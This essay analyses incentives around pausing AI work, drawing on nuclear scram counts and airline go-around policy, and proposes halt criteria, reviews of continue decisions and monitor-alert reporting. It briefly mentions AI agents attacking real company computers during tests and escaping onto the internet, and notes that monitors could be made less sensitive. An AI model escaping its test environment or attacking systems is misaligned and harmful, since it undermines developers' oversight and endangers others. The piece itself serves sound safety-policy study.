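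In this model, scores may also matter less for AI developers than for nuclear plants. Suppose competition raises the loss from a pause from 1 to 20, while the scores still add a penalty of 2. With q at zero, the chance of harm needed to justify a pause is 20 percent without the scores and 22 percent with them. Removing the scores would then change few decisions, because most of the loss comes from falling behind competitors. Customers would still notice which AI model worked better without a published ranking.

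### How a pause differs from a scram

A scram takes seconds and the plant is usually back in service within days or weeks, but an AI developer's pause may last months. Engineers can save a partly trained model and resume training later, but the developer may not recover the time it has lost to rivals.

The scram is a better parallel for some halts than for others. If an AI agent starts attacking a real company's computers during a test, someone has to stop it quickly, often without knowing exactly what is wrong. An operator deciding whether to trip a reactor is in a similar position. A measure that made staff hesitate for even ten minutes could do harm.

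Putting off a training run for six weeks leaves time for meetings and outside advice, so it is more like a plant owner's decision to shut down for maintenance than an operator's decision to trip a reactor manually. In 1991 the NRC warned state commissions that owners might delay maintenance shutdowns to meet a target for electricity output. Judging an AI developer by revenue growth could create similar pressure, especially near the end of a quarter.

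Some halts would disrupt so little that they would barely change any of the six measures. If a developer cut off live internet access for its internal tests as a precaution, the tests might become less realistic, but customers would keep their product and training would continue. The measures would therefore give the developer little reason to avoid such a halt.

Reactors and AI companies also differ in who decides to stop. A reactor operator may trip the reactor on their own authority and usually feels only part of the penalty. At an AI company, executives decide on long pauses, and they answer to shareholders and feel the full penalty. In the numerical example with q at zero, someone who felt a tenth of the penalty would halt once the chance of harm passed 1.2 percent, while someone who felt all of it would wait until the chance passed 3 percent. Executives can also weigh consequences that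 an engineer may not see, including the effect on other companies, so the higher threshold does not always reflect bad judgement.

The largest difference is that a pause may help a rival. When one reactor trips, no other plant becomes more dangerous. If a careful AI developer pauses and a less careful one takes the lead, some of the harm that the pause was meant to prevent may happen anyway. Let s be the share of the expected harm that a rival would cause instead. With q at zero, a pause is worthwhile when

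(1 − s)hH > C + k

where h is the chance of harm, H its size, C the cost of stopping and k the penalty. If s is one half, the required chance doubles from 3 to 6 percent.

Kaplan and Anthropic made this argument against pausing alone. It is strongest when the danger comes from a capability that several companies will soon reach, and much weaker when the danger lies in one developer's own systems. If OpenAI stops a test because its agents are escaping onto the internet, a rival does not take over that risk, so s is close to zero.

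A pause could also make rivals more careful. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that responsible practices spread because companies compete for staff. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. If the same happened with pauses, s could be negative, and a developer would have more reason to pause. But his evidence is his own account of hiring, and copying a practice usually requires a much smaller sacrifice than giving up several weeks in a race.

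Critics disagree about how to respond to the competition. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The disagreement is mainly about how quickly the danger is growing and what China would do, and developers' scores are a small part of it.

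### The case for measuring speed and reliability

Measures that penalise a pause often exist for good reasons. A company that runs its customer service on an AI model needs to know that the model will be available, and an uptime guarantee gives the developer a reason to prevent careless outages. Capability rankings help buyers choose a model that can do the job. Investors need growth figures because they are risking their money.

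Delay can also harm people who would benefit from better models. Amodei hopes that AI will help to cure major diseases within the next decade, and an unnecessary pause would harm patients who need those cures. Some penalty for stopping is therefore reasonable, as it is for reactors. A developer that keeps halting its training because its security is poor should look worse than one that rarely needs to.

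A developer could also use pauses for publicity. When Anthropic called in June for an option to slow down, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa said he did not think it was "a genuine call to slow down" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). Nolan notes that the summer's training pauses came while both companies were reportedly preparing to go public. The timing does not show that they paused for that reason, and both had recently had serious incidents.

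Outsiders would still find it hard to tell whether a developer had given anything up by pausing. A developer could announce that it had delayed a training run by six weeks for safety when the chips it needed were going to arrive six weeks late anyway. If customers or regulators rewarded pauses, or excused poor figures whenever a developer said it had paused, companies would have a reason to describe ordinary delays as precautions.

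Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish how they divide their computing power between research on new capabilities and other work. A real slowdown would then appear as a smaller share for capabilities research. They concede that their basic method cannot reliably verify a slowdown if companies try to evade it, but estimate that stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent.

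## Can a count be built that does not punish caution?

A count can be designed to reduce the penalty for a precautionary stop, but every design that regulators and companies have tried leaves some way to improve the figure without improving safety. The most promising approach records the trouble, whether or not anyone stopped, and reviews decisions to carry on as closely as decisions to stop. Promising not to blame people for stopping may not be enough to get them to stop when they should. Few airline pilots say their company reprimands them for abandoning a landing, yet crews abandon only about 3 percent of the approaches that airline rules generally tell them to abandon.

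| Remedy | Where people have tried it | Main loophole |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out precautionary stops | US airline punctuality figures | Poor maintenance can pass as caution |
| Count the disturbance | Airlines' flight data programmes | The total depends on the definition and the sensors |
| Weight events by severity | Complicated reactor scrams | A lucky outcome can hide a bad decision |
| Count missed stops | Airlines' go-around compliance rates | Needless stops, or looser criteria |
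| Promise no blame | Airlines' go-around policies | Carrying on may bring no blame either |
| Keep the figures confidential | INPO's indicators | Outsiders cannot press for improvement |

### Leaving out precautionary stops

In September 1987 the US Department of Transportation began requiring the largest airlines to report how many of their domestic flights arrived on time, meaning less than 15 minutes late. The department's *Amendments to the On-time Disclosure Rule* (1995) explains that the original rule excluded flights cancelled or delayed by 15 minutes or more because of a mechanical problem that the airline had reported to the FAA, the federal aviation regulator. The department estimated that such problems affected about 4 percent of flights.

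James Oberstar, a member of Congress, later said the exemption had been wise because the reports were meant to make airlines change their behaviour, not take risks. He saw no good in "giving an airline a black mark for fixing an airplane". Jerome Lederer, the safety expert whom INPO quoted in its 1989 letter to the NRC, thought the rule was dangerous even with the exemption. The passage in Taylor shows that Lederer knew mechanical delays did not count.

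The department ended the exemption in January 1995. It wanted passengers to know how reliably each airline had its aircraft ready to fly. The change also cut the airlines' paperwork by 840 hours, because they no longer had to separate out the mechanical delays.

That same month, a maintenance workshop at a government safety conference asked for the exemption back, arguing that the new count intimidated maintenance staff and encouraged unsafe practices. Northwest, Southwest and America West agreed. They pointed out that a single employee can decide to hold an aircraft for a mechanical fault, while several people, including government staff, share a decision about bad weather. A lone mechanic is in much the same position as a reactor operator deciding whether to trip the reactor when in doubt. But the three airlines generally had the best punctuality figures, so they had a commercial reason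 to want the exemption.

The Department of Transportation's *Amendments to the On-Time Disclosure Rule* (1999) summarises their competitors' comments on the exemption's loopholes. An airline could also leave out later flights if it blamed their lateness on the original fault, and Delta wanted to limit the exemption to the first flight. United noted that airlines classified mechanical delays differently. USAir argued that the exemption rewarded airlines with older aircraft or less rigorous preventive maintenance.

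The department considered restoring the exemption but decided against it in 1999. It said there had been no incident in which an airline flew an unairworthy aircraft to improve its punctuality. Robert Baker, an American Airlines executive, had argued that if mechanics were releasing unsafe aircraft to avoid delays, delays would have fallen, but they had not.

Baker's test could reveal only a large effect. If mechanics had wrongly released one in 20 of the aircraft with mechanical delays, overall punctuality would have risen by about 0.2 percentage points, which a few days of good weather could also cause. The lack of incidents is also limited evidence, because flights after a hurried inspection are usually uneventful. Still, the department had used the full count for four years and had seen no sign of serious harm. The rule also set no minimum standard for punctuality, so a single delay never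 mattered as much as a fourth scram does at a nuclear plant.

Airlines already report the cause of each delay, and until now they have put maintenance under "Air Carrier", the category for causes within their control. In September 2026 the Department of Transportation adopted a compromise that Congress had ordered two years earlier. The department's *Cause of Airline Delay and Cancellation Categories* (2026) creates a separate category for ten kinds of event, including unscheduled maintenance that an airline cannot defer. The travel website Upgraded Points reports that the change takes effect on 1 February 2027, instead of in October 2026 as first planned.

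This is better than the 1987 exemption because the delays stay in the public record. But an airline with poor preventive maintenance will have more unscheduled repairs, and these will now appear under a heading that implies the airline was not at fault. The department also expects the label to lead airlines to give passengers fewer free meals, hotel rooms and other compensation.

### Counting the disturbance

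An aircraft coming in to land has to be within set limits for speed, rate of descent and alignment by a certain height, often 1,000 or 500 feet. Pilots call an approach outside those limits unstable. Most airlines require the crew to go around from an unstable approach, which means abandoning the landing, climbing away and usually trying again. The aircraft records the deviation whether the crew lands or goes around, so an airline can count unstable approaches without penalising the crews that go around.

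The reactor model shows why this helps. Let p be the chance that a disturbance enters the record if the operator waits, and let k now be the penalty for each recorded disturbance. Tripping the reactor costs C + k, while waiting costs qC + hH + pk. The operator should trip when

hH > (1 − q)C + (1 − p)k

If instruments record every disturbance, p is 1 and the penalty no longer affects the decision. In an ordinary scram count, p equals q because a disturbance is recorded only if the reactor trips. With the earlier values and q at 0.5, a scram count raises the chance of harm needed to justify a trip from 0.5 to 1.5 percent. If instruments caught 90 percent of disturbances, that threshold would be 0.7 percent.

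This remedy does little when an operator has a doubt that no instrument records, such as a suspicion that a steady gauge is wrong. The total also depends on how the event is defined. Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, note that the FAA's shared safety database classed an approach as unstable only if it exceeded more than two limits. Most airline policies required a go-around once an approach exceeded one limit.

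A count of disturbances can also draw attention away from dangers it misses. Blajev and Curtis found that airlines relied mainly on reducing unstable approaches to prevent landing accidents. But in just over half of the runway excursions over a 16-year period, the approach was fully stable and things went wrong only during the landing.

### Weighting events by severity

A count can also protect precautionary stops by giving them little weight if nothing serious was happening. The NRC's indicator for complicated scrams does this by leaving out trips that go smoothly. The simulator-based categories for self-driving cars in *California Disengagement Reports tell us a little more* would also grade each predicted collision by severity and separate overcautious cars that blocked traffic from those that did not.

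Grading events by their outcome has a serious flaw, because it gives little weight to reckless decisions that happen to end well. In August 2026 the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) warned of a rise in unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. According to AIN's *Aircraft Go-arounds Are a Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the CAA found that continuing made a later problem, such as a hard landing, 80 to 100 times more likely. Many of these landings were uneventful, and the CAA feared that crews and airlines would take that as proof the risk had been acceptable.

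It is safer to grade an event by how far conditions had departed from normal before anyone knew the outcome. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), a report by a US government and industry group, separates "egregious" unstable approaches from the rest. In data from 2015 to 2018, crews went around after 3 percent of all unstable approaches and 16 percent of egregious ones. Crews evidently responded to severity, but they still continued 84 percent of the egregious approaches, and most of those landings would not appear in a count of accidents.

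### Counting missed stops

An airline can also count the go-arounds that crews should have made and did not, so that failures to act appear in its records. Blajev and Curtis recommended that airlines set targets for the share of unstable approaches that crews abandon, and follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. A couple of airlines told them that their crews abandoned close to 100 percent of unstable approaches. Those figures came from private conversations, but they suggest that a rate of 3 percent is not inevitable.

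In the reactor model, when q is 0.5 and k is 2, counting both kinds of scram raises the penalty for tripping, relative to waiting, by 1. A penalty of 10 for a missed trip would offset that increase even if reviewers found only one missed trip in ten. NRC staff proposed something similar for Grand Gulf's slow response in 2016.

Rewarding people for stopping could lead them to stop needlessly. Pilots reported that about one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's limits, so a crew trying to meet a target of abandoning 100 percent of unstable approaches could add risk. An airline could also meet its target by loosening its definition of an unstable approach. The total would then exclude mild cases, leaving the severe ones that crews are more likely to abandon anyway.

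Some loosening of the existing go-around criteria may be justified. Blajev and Curtis concluded that the criteria may call for go-arounds when the risk is very low, and that pilots found them unrealistic. They suggested letting crews agree on limited adjustments before starting the descent. For example, if a crew must normally touch down within seven seconds of crossing the start of the runway or go around, it might allow ten seconds on a long, dry runway. Agreeing beforehand matters because a crew already committed to landing has a reason to find any limit too strict.

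### Promising no blame

Under a no-fault go-around policy, an airline promises not to punish pilots for abandoning a landing. The promise applies even if the go-around turns out to have been unnecessary, so it protects a decision that was reasonable at the time.

According to Blajev and Curtis, 35 to 40 of every 1,000 approaches are unstable, and crews still go around on only about one of those. To find out why, the researchers surveyed 2,340 pilots. If a pilot had experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing in the previous five years, the researchers chose at random which one the pilot should recall. The table compares the pilots' answers.

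| Survey answer | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| My company reprimands pilots for go-arounds | 7% | 4% |
| My company reprimands pilots for unstable approaches | 50% | 45% |
| I expected the company to support a go-around (out of 6) | 5.06 | 4.95 |
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (out of 6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Colleagues or professional pressure influenced me to land (out of 4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |

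Fear of the company does not seem to explain the decisions to land, because both groups expected support for going around. The groups differed greatly in how dangerous they remembered the approach seeming, though hindsight may account for some of this, since a safe landing can make an approach seem less risky in memory than it felt. Colleagues also mattered, as 56 percent of pilots across the whole survey who recalled a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to make one, compared with 13 percent of those who recalled a landing.

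No-fault policies may still help, since crews might go around even less often if airlines punished them for it. But these policies remove only the blame for a go-around, which still takes fuel, time and effort, while an unstable landing usually ends well and, according to about half the pilots, brings no reprimand.

In its 2026 notice, the CAA deals with this by treating a go-around as the normal response to an unstable approach and asking crews to justify continuing. A captain may still decide to land, but should be able to name "a specific, identifiable hazard" that makes going around more dangerous, such as another aircraft in the way. Schedule pressure and a lack of confidence in flying a go-around are not acceptable reasons. A reviewer can check the captain's reason against what the captain knew at the time, however the landing went. The notice is too recent for anyone to know whether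 this works.

### Keeping the figures confidential

INPO tried to keep pressure out of the control room by limiting who dealt with the indicators. It discussed them mainly with senior executives and discouraged outside organisations from using them for their own purposes. It also told its evaluators to write about a plant's actual faults rather than its indicators, which might only be symptoms. An operator who rarely hears about the scram count has less reason to think about it during an emergency.

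The drawback is that outsiders can't tell when an industry is tolerating a problem. Organisations that tracked go-around compliance told Blajev and Curtis off the record that it had long been between 3 and 5 percent. Passengers had no way to choose an airline with a better rate. Even among the 128 managers who answered a survey, only 45 percent said they knew their company's rate, and those who gave an estimate put it at 34 percent on average. Yet 91 percent said their companies had programmes to analyse flight data.

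Published punctuality figures had more effect. A government study in 1986 and 1987 found that only 40 to 50 percent of flights at eight large airports arrived on time. In December 1994 the reporting airlines' figures ranged from 73 to 84 percent. The comparison overstates how much service improved, because the later figures left out mechanical delays and much of the gain came from more realistic timetables. But it shows that airlines respond to a public number, which is a reason to publish safety figures and to choose them carefully.

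A reasonable compromise would be to publish totals for disturbances, stops and missed stops, and keep the reviews of individual decisions confidential. The public could then see whether a company was improving, and an operator would not have to publicly explain one doubtful trip.

### Writing halt criteria in advance

Aviation and nuclear safety experts designed these remedies for their own fields, so most of the lessons for AI developers are inferences. Some AI developers and researchers have made related proposals.

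An AI developer's equivalent of the limits for a stable approach would be a written list of conditions for halting. It might require staff to stop a test if an agent reaches a computer outside the test environment or if the monitoring system fails. The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped in February 2026 was a broader version of this.

The compulsory wait after training that Dario Amodei proposed in 2026 would go further by applying to every developer. Nobody would have to argue for stopping, and a developer would not fall behind rivals under the same law. The wait would not help staff who became worried during a training run.

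Written criteria also make it possible to count missed halts. A developer can relax the criteria when they become inconvenient, but publishing dated versions would at least let outsiders see the change. Because no list covers every danger, employees would still need permission to stop for reasons not on it.

### Separating voluntary halts from incidents

A public report could list precautionary halts under their own heading, as the new airline rule does for urgent maintenance. Anthropic's six-week training delay would go there, while OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face breach would appear as a response to an incident. Readers could then see both pauses without assuming that a cautious developer had caused more harm.

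Developers could also report how often their monitoring systems raised a serious alert and how often staff then halted the work. Each alert would count whether or not anyone stopped. Reports could give more weight to alerts involving models with live internet access or working passwords, even if no harm followed. But an outside evaluator would need to check that the developer had not made its monitors less sensitive.

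To reduce suspicion that it had relabelled an ordinary delay as a precaution, a developer could record its reasons when the halt begins, before it knows what the investigation will find. The computing figures that Dean and Larsen want developers to publish would be another check.

### Exempting safety withdrawals from service contracts

A recent airline case suggests how a contract could protect a developer that withdraws a model for safety reasons. On 28 November 2025 the FAA ordered airlines to replace or modify flight-control computers in some Airbus aircraft. Many airlines had promised passengers meals and hotel rooms for disruptions within the airlines' control. The Department of Transportation said in *Airline Customer Service Commitments for Controllable Flight Disruptions* (2025) that it would not take action against airlines that withheld these benefits when the urgent repairs caused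 the disruption. Airlines still had to report the delays as their own.

An AI service contract could likewise waive refunds when a developer withdraws a model for safety reasons, but still record the lost hours as downtime. A developer that withdrew a model for a day would then report lower availability for the month but owe no refunds for that day.

The airlines, however, were obeying a regulator's order, while a developer would decide for itself whether to pause and could describe an ordinary breakdown as a safety measure. Officials planned to ask whether a flight would have been late without the required repairs. A contract could include a similar test, limit the number of exempt hours, and require the developer to give the customer a written reason. The customer would still bear the losses from the interruption, so it might reasonably ask for access to an older model in the meantime.

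### Reviewing decisions to continue

If a developer reviews only its halts, its staff will learn that only stopping leads to questions. The developer could also require a short written reason whenever staff continue after a serious alert, much as the CAA expects of a captain who lands from an unstable approach. An acceptable reason might be that stopping would leave a customer's hospital system without a backup, but a release due on Friday would not be enough.

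Reviewers would then examine a sample of decisions to halt and to continue, using only the information staff had at the time. They would criticise a careless decision to continue even if nothing went wrong, and accept a reasonable halt even if the alarm was false. Outside evaluators with the kind of access Anthropic has agreed to give could do some of this work. The developer could publish how many decisions the reviewers examined and how many they thought were wrong, and keep the details confidential to protect its staff and security.

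Such a review depends on alerts and written records, so it would miss an engineer who had a private doubt and said nothing. Prompting from colleagues may be the best remedy, since pilots who went around were about four times as likely as those who didn't to remember someone in the cockpit suggesting it.
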